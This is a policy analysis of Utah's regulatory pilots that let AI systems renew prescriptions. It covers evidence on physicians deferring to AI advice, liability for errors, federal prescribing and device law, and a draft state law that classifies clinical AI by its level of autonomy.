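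*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested deference more directly. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

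The important cases for a safety reviewer are the 48 in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions came from exam-style tests, but the results suggest that reviewers are most likely to miss a mistake when the AI gives a convincing reason for it.

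Training physicians may not keep them from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training on AI. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice, and the other half could consult advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

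Other research is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists, compared physicians' notes with and without the chatbot's help and found no detectable change in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But those physicians saw the patients themselves, while a physician reviewing a renewal may have only the information the AI collected. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which AI screening combined with physician review caught more medication errors than either did alone.

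Prior review is therefore worth having, but the agreement rate it produces is probably somewhat too high.

### Why agreement is not the same as benefit

Even a fair agreement rate doesn't show whether patients did well afterwards.

Normand and colleagues summarise a trial covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their work. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, but patients' reports of how they were doing showed no significant difference in the short term. Fewer errors may still have helped some patients in ways the trial was too short to detect.

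Harm from a bad renewal can also take months to appear. Suppose a man renews his blood pressure tablets in March and the reviewing physician agrees with the AI. The renewal counts as a success in that month's report. In August, a blood test shows that his kidneys have been getting worse and that he needed a different dose. By then, his medication group may already have left prior review.

Doctronic might never hear about the problem. The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), requires the company to report an adverse health outcome only if it "becomes aware" of one. The man's usual doctor may not connect the problem to the renewal either. Doctronic leaves it to the patient to tell the original prescriber, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, although it does send its data to Surescripts, where the doctor could find the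 renewal.

Doctronic's pilot leaves most outcome measures to later phases, so the Office could approve lighter checking before it knows whether the renewals improve patients' health.

Even good safety data would miss some effects. Michelle Mello pointed out that patients who renew without seeing a physician lose a chance for preventive care, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A woman could safely renew her thyroid prescription but miss the appointment at which a doctor would have noticed that her cancer screening was overdue.

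### The case for the state's method

Utah has good reasons not to take the stricter approach of waiting for long-term outcome data before letting AI renew anything.

The tasks are narrow and most of the medicines are fairly low-risk, which rules out many of the worst mistakes. The NHS study offers some support for this. A clinician judged that 92% of the AI's failures would have caused mild harm or none if someone had followed the advice unchecked. Another 7.5% would have caused moderate harm, and one failure, a recommendation to stop a heart medicine abruptly, could have caused severe harm.

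The pilots also produce monthly reports that the Office can audit. Ordinary clinics rarely measure how often their refill approvals are right, so even an imperfect agreement rate may be more evidence of accuracy than most patients' current doctors could offer.

Delays in renewing a prescription can also harm patients. Stopping apixaban early raises the risk of a stroke, and stopping sertraline suddenly can cause dizziness and anxiety. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited the same figure of 125,000 deaths a year as Doctronic, along with $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. It noted that a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI renewal could take minutes.

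These figures show that the problem is serious, but not how much of it the pilots could solve. They cover people who miss medicines for any reason, including side effects and forgetting. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle blames 30% of the problem on difficulty getting a prescription, which would mean roughly 37,500 deaths a year nationally. But that share includes people who can't afford their medicine, he told Fierce Healthcare, and faster renewals won't lower the price.

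Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and "deploy first while promising to study performance later". This is partly unfair, because the Office has to approve the benchmarks and the first phase is a form of testing before the AI acts alone. His criticism will be stronger if the Office approves lighter checking based only on agreement rates.

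### A study that would give stronger evidence

Utah has little earlier research to build on. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues knew of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing when they wrote *The Clinician's Veto* (2026). In that trial, an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a complication of transplants, and physicians could veto the prescription. Their survey of 136 US prescribers found that 23.5% supported AI refills of low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off for patients without complex conditions. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions. These results suggest that most clinicians would want better evidence, though the survey didn't measure safety.

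The Office could improve the first phase cheaply by making two changes:

1. **Hide the AI's answer in half the cases.** The physician would record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. If agreement were 97% when physicians saw the answer first and 90% when they didn't, the difference would be a direct estimate of deference.
2. **Add test cases with known errors.** Evaluators could put invented patients into the review queue, such as someone whose blood thinner is no longer safe, and count how many mistakes the physicians catch. This would show how far to trust a run of 250 reviews without a serious error.

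Neither change would measure patients' health. That would take a randomised trial in which consenting patients who ask for a renewal are assigned by chance to the AI, with sampled review, or to a physician by telehealth. Randomisation matters because people choose whether to use these services. The Office acknowledges in its memorandum that this unknown self-selection makes the pilot's safety and effectiveness hard to judge. For example, if Doctronic's users were younger and healthier than other patients, its results would look good even if the AI added nothing.

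Researchers would follow both groups for a year through pharmacy and hospital records. They would count days without medicine, emergency visits and hospital admissions, and check blood pressure or laboratory results where relevant. The people judging whether a medicine caused an admission wouldn't know the patient's group.

Such a trial would have to be large to detect rare harm. If 1% of patients in the physician group had a serious medication problem during the year, researchers would need nearly 8,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 1.5% in the other group. A trial with about 1,500 patients in each group could detect a drop from 60% to 55% in the share of patients with controlled blood pressure. Either trial would require extending the 12-month pilot, because recruiting patients and following each of them for a year would take longer than that.

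## Who answers for an error, and what federal law allows

Some renewals will be wrong, however well the Office measures a pilot. Under the present agreements, the company running the AI bears most of the responsibility when an error harms a patient. The prescription also carries a physician's name, even if that physician never saw the case. Utah can't waive federal restrictions on who may prescribe, or the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) authority over medical devices, including some software.

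### One harmful renewal

Walter, a hypothetical 71-year-old patient, takes the blood thinner apixaban for an irregular heartbeat. Suppose Doctronic's pilot has reached its second phase for blood thinners, in which the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review them afterwards. Walter tells the AI that he has had stomach pain and black stools for a week, which are signs of a bleeding ulcer. The AI should escalate his case, but it renews the prescription instead. The pharmacist fills it, and four days later Walter is in hospital with severe bleeding.

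Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the Medical Licensing Board, cited blood thinners and stomach ulcers as an example of the risk (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). According to Tanner, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic renewal in early November 2026, so for now a physician would also have to miss the warning for such an error to reach a patient.

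Walter can sue Doctronic. Its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waives none of his legal remedies and makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. Doctronic also agrees to bear the cost of claims against the Office and the Division arising from its work under the agreement.

To win, Walter would normally have to prove that his care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused his injury. The black stools make the first part fairly easy to prove. In a less obvious case, Doctronic could argue that its system followed a protocol the state had accepted. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot's safeguards as "designed to replicate the standard of care", which Doctronic could cite in support. A court wouldn't have to agree, since the contract disclaims any state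 endorsement.

Walter would also need evidence of what he told the AI. Doctronic promises to log every decision point, and his lawyer could demand the log during a lawsuit. But the contract exempts the AI from the telehealth law's requirement to keep medical records and make them available to each patient. Although other health records laws still apply, the exemption could make it harder for Walter to find out what went wrong before he decides whether to sue.

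### Disclaimers and insurance

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that its contracts prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their user terms. Nolla Health's contract includes this ban, but the main text of Doctronic's older contract does not.

| Subject | Doctronic, signed October 2025 | Nolla Health, signed September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
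| Disclaimers in user terms | No ban | Terms "shall not disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs |
| State review of user terms | None required | The company submits them before launch |
| Who keeps the right to sue | Any user or third party who suffers harm | Any user or third party who suffers physical harm, "except as related to the relief granted" |

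The missing ban may explain why Doctronic had terms that denied liability for malpractice. The Office later proposed deleting those terms. August AI and Expect Fitness signed within two weeks of Nolla Health, so their contracts probably resemble Nolla's more than Doctronic's.

Nolla's contract, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also published, is stronger on disclaimers but weaker on remedies. The exception for "relief granted" should matter little in an ordinary malpractice case, because the relief concerns the Division's enforcement. But a company's lawyer might use it to argue that a patient can't base a claim on the licensing rules the state has set aside. The ban on disclaimers may also allow an arbitration clause, which changes where a patient brings a claim without openly limiting what the company owes. The Office can check for one when it reviews the terms.

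The Office says that before enrolling any patients, each company must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI-initiated clinical risks. The Office's public answers set no minimum amount for either option.

A self-insured company pays claims from its own money. A large hospital system can do this safely, but a start-up may not be able to. August AI's October 2025 funding round raised $3 million, and one severe brain injury can cost more than that. Patients often sue years after an injury, while a pilot's first term lasts 12 months. Many malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a company closed or dropped its cover after the pilot, Walter could win a judgment that nobody would pay. The Office could prevent this by requiring cover for several years after the last renewal.

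### What the Division gives up enforcing

Under Doctronic's contract, the Division "will forgo any enforcement action for unlawful conduct" when the AI authorises renewals as agreed, provided the company abides by the terms. A separate clause protects the physicians named on the prescriptions. It covers a provider whom Doctronic employs or contracts, if the provider relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber for such renewals" and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. The Division then won't enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct for that act.

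In Walter's case, the clause would probably protect the prescriber of record from discipline, because that physician never saw the renewal before it went out. It probably wouldn't protect a physician who reviewed the renewal beforehand and carelessly approved it, because that physician would have done more than serve as the prescriber of record.

The condition about contact has a sensible purpose, since a physician who treats a patient should meet the usual standards. But it also creates a bad incentive, because a prescriber of record who noticed something odd and phoned Walter or his pharmacist could lose the protection.

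The Office tells patients that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the clause. The Office could argue that the standards still exist and that the Division has only agreed not to enforce them for one narrow act, but that distinction would matter little to a physician facing possible discipline.

This leaves a gap in professional accountability, because Doctronic has no medical licence to lose and the Division has promised not to act against the licensed physician. The Division might get around its promise to the company by arguing that the AI's failure to escalate broke the safety protocol and therefore the contract. Otherwise, the main sanctions are removal from the programme, a lawsuit and any applicable civil or criminal penalties.

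The Division's promise doesn't stop Walter from suing the physician. The physician might reply that they never treated him, and Walter's lawyer would argue that issuing a prescription is treatment. It is hard to predict which would succeed.

### The pharmacist's share

Pharmacists have their own duty to check a prescription before filling it, often called corresponding responsibility. The strictest federal version applies to controlled substances, which the pilots exclude, but ordinary professional standards still require pharmacists to check for dangerous doses and interactions. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles & Brady, raises but does not answer the question of how this duty applies when an AI made the renewal decision.

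Walter's pharmacist would see a label marking the renewal as AI-generated, but nothing about his black stools. The pharmacist would be hard to blame unless Walter mentioned his symptoms at the counter or the pharmacy's records showed a new medicine that raises the risk of bleeding.

Pharmacists can catch some errors more easily than the AI can. For example, a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, and Drug Topics noted that Doctronic's AI can't. If courts came to expect such checks whenever the AI label appears, pharmacists would take on more work and legal risk. The clause that protects Doctronic's physicians doesn't cover an independent pharmacist.

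Pharmacists outside Utah face more uncertainty. Doctronic's contract covers renewals sent to pharmacists licensed in Utah. If a patient visiting another state wanted to transfer a renewed prescription there, the pharmacist might not know whether it was valid. Quarles warned that most states' laws are based on the assumption that a licensed human issued the prescription.

### Can a physician answer for a prescription they never saw?

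The Office says a physician approves every renewal, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set" for the AI. On this view, a physician who approves the rules in advance also approves each prescription that follows them, and a practitioner is always accountable for the order.

Some medical care already works this way. Under a standing order, a nurse can give a flu vaccine to someone the signing physician will never meet. But the nurse is a licensed professional who can notice that the patient looks ill and can lose that licence for carelessness. Software has no licence, so the physician has to take more of the responsibility.

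The physician may also have had little say in the protocol. Doctronic proposed it, and the contract doesn't require the prescriber of record to have written or approved any of it. Perrone reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the refill programme was a doctor, though outside clinicians had reviewed the proposal.

Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician, thinks the physician's name obscures what has happened. He told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human", whatever people call it. Michelle Mello is similarly concerned that Doctronic's accountability is unclear.

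The problem grows as each doctor covers more patients. Doctronic's cofounder Adam Oskowitz told Perrone he envisions AI letting doctors manage thousands more patients. If one physician were the prescriber of record for 1,000 renewals a month and the AI made a serious error in 0.5% of them, that physician's name would be on five dangerous prescriptions a month, and reviewing only a sample would miss most of them.

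Some provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate these devices. Doctors have an interest in this argument, but it fits Utah's pilots well. Doctronic can see every case, test the system and correct faults, which a physician involved in name only cannot do.

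The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir's Joe Lonsdale, proposes going further and licensing the company itself as a health care provider. Under its model bill, a patient who relied on such a service would have a provider–patient relationship with the company, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). That would make it much clearer whom Walter should sue. But the bill would also make licenses easy to get, because a company would automatically receive a provisional one on its own sworn statement if the state didn't decide within 90 days. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. Utah's draft law would also make the company answer for errors as a provider.

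It is reasonable to hold a physician responsible for agreeing to a bad protocol, reviewing cases carelessly or ignoring warnings, but much less so for one mistake they didn't see in a system they can't inspect or change. The current contract partly reflects this by protecting the physician from discipline, but it doesn't put an equivalent professional duty on the company.

### The federal rule on prescriptions

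Under section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A refill also needs the prescriber's authorisation. Dispensing a drug without a valid prescription counts as misbranding, which violates federal law.

Utah can waive only its own limits on AI prescribing, although the summary of AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) describes state officials as having waived federal limits too. Doctronic's contract leaves all federal law in force and requires the company to obtain any federal permission it needs.

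States decide who holds a licence, but Utah hasn't given one to the AI. The physician's name therefore also supports the claim that a licensed practitioner issued the prescription, as federal law requires.

That claim is strong during prior review, because a physician decides whether to approve each renewal. In the second phase, it depends on treating a protocol and a name as the physician's own order. Utah's documents are inconsistent about who authorizes the renewal. The Office says in its FAQ that a licensed practitioner still issues the order, but the contract allows Doctronic to use its AI to "authorize the renewal", and the Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot as one in which AI could "legally participate in medical decision-making". A lawyer challenging an AI renewal would probably quote the contract and the announcement.

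### When software is a medical device

Software can be a medical device under federal law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. Among other conditions, exempt software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

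A renewal AI has its best claim to this exemption from FDA regulation when a physician checks its reasoning before approving a renewal. The claim becomes much weaker when Utah reduces human review and lets the AI send renewals directly to a pharmacy, because no professional reviews the recommendation first. Nolla Health and Expect Fitness could face the same question if their systems start treatment without prior review.

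Doctronic's executives see their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Perrone reported that some experts think it now does things the FDA is supposed to oversee. Both positions have some basis, since the system does a doctor's work and is also a product. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

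### What the FDA has signalled

The FDA has not publicly approved Utah's pilots or tried to stop them. In July 2026 a spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. AP wrote that the agency had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

That signal gives companies little lasting protection, because an agency that chooses not to act hasn't ruled a product lawful and can change its mind. The FDA's leadership is also unsettled. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective 4 December. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner.

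The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements apply only to state law, don't interfere with the FDA's authority and are meant to complement it. That describes the contracts correctly, but it doesn't show that the products comply with federal law. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and Oskowitz said, "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side." Under the contract, the Office can ask Doctronic for copies of any federal permits and approvals the pilot requires.

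The FDA is considering how to regulate such systems more generally. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), and it took comments until 19 October. The paper also covers agentic systems, which can carry out tasks with some independence, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* by the law firm Katten. Katten stressed that the FDA's paper is a framework for discussion, not draft guidance or policy.

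According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. By these criteria, August AI's system would become riskier once its outputs no longer needed prior review, even if its software stayed the same. An AI that renewed apixaban unsupervised would rank as much riskier than one that recommended an acne cream for a doctor to approve.

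The FDA also raised the idea of testing these devices somewhat like medical students, comparing them with average clinicians, and monitoring them for changes after launch, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). If the test had known answers, physicians couldn't inflate the score by deferring to the AI, as they can with Utah's agreement rates. The test would still need realistic cases, including patients like Walter who mention a warning sign in passing.

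### Proposals in Washington

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), Representative David Schweikert's bill, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state involved authorises it and the FDA approves it. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

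The bill might not cover Utah's current pilots even if it became law. Quarles notes that the bill would require state law to authorise the technology to prescribe the drug involved, but the Office says its agreements don't license AI companies to practise a regulated profession. The bill's FDA condition would be a bigger obstacle, because the agency said in July that it had authorised no AI chatbots.

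In October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy's PATIENT AI Act was a discussion draft, which senators circulate for comment before introducing a bill, so it changes nothing for Utah's companies yet. Cassidy chairs the Senate committee on health, which had already released a report on reforming the FDA, including the agency's policies on AI and software that supports clinical decisions. He argued that "unnecessary bottlenecks" delay products patients need, according to the College of American Pathologists' *FDA modernization proposals target AI, digital tools*.

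A House Democrat has proposed draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law could help a patient like Walter more directly than changing who may prescribe.

A December 2025 White House executive order told federal agencies to identify and eliminate state laws and policies that obstruct a uniform national AI framework. Utah's approach appears to Quarles to conflict with the order. But Utah's agreements relax restrictions on AI, which makes them a less obvious target than a state law that bans or limits it. An executive order also can't repeal a state law by itself. For now the states are moving faster than Congress. Tanner reported that 22 states had enacted a total of 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026.

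## What "without human review" means, and Utah's draft law

Vaidya wrote that Utah's new pilots could eventually work "without human review". The phrase could mean that clinicians check only some of the AI's decisions, that they approve its rules but never see its decisions, or that no clinician takes part. The Office's draft law would define which kinds of checking count as review.

### Four roles for a clinician

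Ruth, the invented patient who takes lisinopril, has started a diuretic in hospital. Suppose the AI overlooks it and recommends another 90 days of her usual tablets. Her protection depends on what a clinician has to do:

1. A physician checks every renewal first. Someone has a chance to notice the problem before the pharmacist fills the prescription.
2. A physician checks a sample later. Probably nobody looks at Ruth's case. If someone does, she may already have taken both medicines for weeks.
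3. A physician approves only the protocol. Ruth is safe if the protocol makes the AI ask about new medicines and escalate when a patient mentions one, and if the AI follows it. No physician reads her answers.
4. No clinician takes part. The company writes the rules and its software applies them.

All the pilots begin with a check on every output. In their later stages, August AI and Expect Fitness would combine review of a sample of outputs with a protocol approved in advance. No Utah pilot removes clinicians entirely, because the AI must escalate some cases and patients can ask for a human at any time. Vaidya's phrase therefore fits most individual patients in the later stages but overstates what the pilots as a whole would do.

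The Office, by contrast, counts a physician's approval of the protocol as approval of every renewal made under it. In the later stages, a physician usually does not look at the individual patient's case, though a patient who had read only that a physician approves each renewal might expect one to.

The usual phrase for such safeguards, "human in the loop", doesn't settle the question. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), calls the idea "widely endorsed but poorly defined". AMIA suggests distinguishing several loops. In the design loop, for example, clinicians and patients help design the tool. Approving a protocol is roughly this kind of involvement, and a clinician can do it well without knowing about Ruth.

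### The draft's three classes

The State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board list the lack of a definition of autonomous and assistive AI as a regulatory gap. The Office's draft, "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", would supply one. The Office worked on the draft with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the Legislature's 2027 session and posted it on 24 November 2026. It had no bill number at the start of December. The Office calls it "not set in stone" and has asked for comments, according to Nonalgorithmic, a publication by the physician Azra Bihorac that quotes the main provisions.

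Proposed section 26B-2-251 divides clinical AI into three classes, according to how far a system may go on its own:

- An assistive system may write notes or propose a diagnosis, but a licensed provider must make an "affirmative decision" before it takes any clinical action.
- A directive system acts first and leaves the provider's review until later, but it must follow an approved written protocol.
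- An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review".

Review is meaningful only if a licensed provider judges "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it, and has the power to alter or refuse it. Five practices would not count:

1. checking only a sample of the outputs;
2. checking an output once the patient already has it;
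3. confirming nothing more than that the system worked or the paperwork is complete;
4. letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
5. relying on a clinician who is overloaded with outputs, or who lacks the time or information to judge each one.

The fourth exclusion would cover the transplant trial that LaRocco and colleagues described, in which physicians could veto an algorithm's prescription. Excluding vetoes makes sense because a physician who doesn't veto a prescription may have agreed with it or may never have looked at it.

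The fifth is the hardest to apply. A physician who approves 60 renewals an hour spends a minute on each, which may be enough for a statin but too little for a blood thinner. The words about information could matter even more, because a physician who sees only the AI's interview and a list of dispensed medicines can't tell whether Ruth's blood pressure has risen. The Medical Licensing Board could argue that a check based on so little information isn't meaningful, even if a physician does it every time.

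The definition, as quoted, also requires a licence but not knowledge of the field. AMIA wants final clinical choices to rest with people who have "the appropriate knowledge and skillset". Under the draft, a company could argue that a dermatologist's approval of a pelvic floor exercise plan is enough.

### Which class each stage falls into

The table shows how the draft law would apply to the stages the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published, again assuming that it will treat exercise plans like prescriptions.

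| Pilot and stage | When a clinician checks | Meaningful review? | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| August AI, phase 1 | Before each renewal reaches the pharmacist | Yes, with enough time and information | Assistive |
| August AI, phase 2 | After a renewal goes out, if at all | No | Directive |
| Expect Fitness, stage 1 | Before each plan reaches the patient | Yes, with enough time and information | Assistive |
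| Expect Fitness, stage 2 | Weekly, after patients have their plans | No | Integrated autonomous |
| Expect Fitness, stage 3 | Monthly, for at least 10% of plans | No | Integrated autonomous |

The later stages are harder to classify because two of the draft's definitions overlap. An AI that renews prescriptions under a written protocol, with checks afterwards, fits the definition of a directive system. But it also fits the definition of an integrated autonomous system, because it prescribes without meaningful review.

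The most sensible way to separate the systems is by how much of the clinical decision the protocol leaves to the software. August AI's system would only continue a medicine that a clinician had already chosen, while Expect Fitness's would choose the treatment itself.

Both classifications are open to challenge. Expect Fitness could argue that its platform is directive because it only follows an approved protocol. A critic of August AI could argue that deciding whether a medicine is still right is central to prescribing. Public Citizen made that argument to the Office in May, before the draft existed, and denied that renewal is merely "an administrative exercise" that companies can automate with little risk.

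The answer may not matter much in practice, because the draft places the same main restrictions on both classes. Whether a system counts as assistive matters far more. A company could avoid those restrictions by paying a physician to approve everything in seconds. Each click might count as an "affirmative decision" even though nobody had meaningfully reviewed the output. Lawmakers could close this gap by including meaningful review in the definition of an assistive system.

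Consumer chatbots raise a similar problem. August's free service already discusses symptoms and lab reports, and no clinician reviews its answers. If a court decided that this amounts to diagnosis, the chatbot would be integrated autonomous and would need the state's permission, even though August describes it as a wellness companion.

### What unsupervised AI would need

Proposed section 58-1-514 would allow directive and integrated autonomous systems in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement. August AI and Expect Fitness already have agreements that provide for lighter review, so they would mainly need the Office's approval for each reduction in review. A competitor without such an agreement couldn't offer the same service.

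The draft therefore depends on the sandbox law, parts of which are due to expire in July 2027. If lawmakers passed the draft and let the sandbox lapse, no company could get the agreement it needed, and the law would effectively ban unsupervised clinical AI. Even if they extended the sandbox, each pilot can last three years at most, so a successful product would still need another change in the law to stay on the market.

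A new law could also affect pilots already running. Nolla Health's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to follow changes in the law during its pilot. If a change affects whether part of the agreement is enforceable, the Office may demand an amendment, and the old terms apply until the parties sign one. If they can't agree on an amendment, the agreement ends. August AI's and Expect Fitness's agreements probably contain the same clause.

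The draft would bar any agreement from waiving malpractice liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says patients already keep their malpractice remedies, so this would change little for the current pilots, but it would stop a future director from giving up those remedies to attract a company.

The bigger change is that if a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft would treat whoever controls it as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. Controllers would include the developer and anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to run, set up, limit or switch off the system. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them.

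Walter, the hypothetical patient who bled after an AI renewed his blood thinner, wouldn't have to persuade a court that a software company owes him a provider's duties. And if the company had run out of money, he could collect from someone else who controlled the system.

The draft is less clear about who that would be. Bihorac notes that the text doesn't rule out a hospital that configures such a system. Microsoft supplies August AI's cloud servers and language models, so it may be able to disable the service in practice, although it has no say in any patient's care. Read literally, the draft could make Microsoft liable for a bad renewal.

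That would fit poorly with the aim stated in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work*, which is a rule that places responsibility "where the real decision was made" instead of on the easiest party to name. That description fits a developer that designs and tests the renewal system much better than a company that rents out servers.

### Duties on hospitals

For every AI tool it runs, a hospital would have to answer six questions in writing under proposed section 26B-2-252:

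- Which version is running?
- Which of the three classes does it belong to?
- Which patients does the hospital use it on?
- Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it?
- Whom must staff tell when it fails?
- Who answers a legal claim?

University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health would therefore have to document even their note-taking software, whether or not they proposed a pilot. The state would enforce these duties through hospital licences. A start-up such as August AI has no hospital licence, so this part of the draft would presumably not apply to it.

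A hospital also couldn't require anyone to use an AI tool as a condition of employment, payment or insurance coverage, so a nurse who distrusted a tool could decline to use it without losing her job.

Before using a predictive tool, hospitals would have to find out how its maker built it and how well it performs. Federal policy is moving the other way, and from 28 December 2026 certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose this information, Nonalgorithmic reports. A large hospital system can insist on disclosure when negotiating a contract, but a small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power.

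Bihorac also asks who will do the reviewing for a whole health system. This is probably the strongest practical objection to the draft, because careful review takes clinicians' time, which Utah is short of, and saving that time is one of the main reasons to use AI.

### Protection for clinicians who follow the AI

Under proposed section 78B-3-429, neither using AI nor declining to use it would in itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician acts on a wrong output, the court would presume that the clinician took proper care, unless something the system displayed could reasonably have exposed the error. The patient could defeat the presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Hospitals and developers would get no such protection, including for how they select, set up and monitor the system.

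Suppose a physician had approved Walter's renewal in advance. If the screen included his answer about black stools, the presumption would fail, because a reasonable doctor would have recognised them as a sign of bleeding. If the AI had left that answer out of its summary, the physician would probably be protected and Walter would have to pursue the company.

A company could therefore shield its physicians by showing them less information. The two rules together discourage this, because a physician with too little information can't give meaningful review, and the company would then risk having its product classed as autonomous.

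The presumption seems to help clinicians less when they overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong, and jurors may judge them harshly. In a study Nonalgorithmic describes, Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University gave 652 adults an account of a malpractice claim against a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the account didn't involve AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The latter figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

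Reading a short case is very different from sitting through a trial, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Still, a doctor who knows about them has a reason to follow an AI she doubts, which would make her review a weaker safeguard.

In a second study by the same group, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for a radiologist who had also read it beforehand. Hiding the AI's answer until Utah's reviewing physicians have recorded their own could therefore reduce both their legal risk and their tendency to defer to the AI.

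### Licensing a company or permitting a task

The Cicero Institute's model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license an AI company as a health care provider and let unsupervised AI operate entirely outside the sandbox. The American Medical Association also accepts that AI may take over some clinical functions, but objects to treating the AI as a doctor. It published a governance framework on 13 October 2026 and a brief on liability on 29 October. The table compares the three approaches, using Nonalgorithmic's account of version 2.1 of the bill and of the association's two documents.

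| Question | Utah's draft | Model licensing bill | American Medical Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets permission? | One AI product, for a limited trial | A company, as a licensed provider | An AI system, for a defined clinical function |
| What must it show? | Benchmarks set in its agreement | Performance at least equal to "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider", after a provisional licence of two years | Evidence at the start and continued good performance |
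| Who answers for an error? | Anyone who controls an unsupervised system | The company, with a cap on non-economic damages for sandbox participants | Each party, according to its authority, information and ability to prevent harm |
| What about the physician? | Presumed careful unless the error was reasonably detectable | The company's medical director has no automatic liability for the AI's outputs | Answers for judgment the physician can meaningfully exercise |

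The best argument for licensing is that it would settle the rules for the long term. A company would know what standard it had to meet and could invest for longer than three years, and a patient would know whom to sue. The Cicero Institute also argues that risk-averse laws push people towards unregulated consumer tools. August is a fair example, since it had millions of users before Utah agreed to any pilot.

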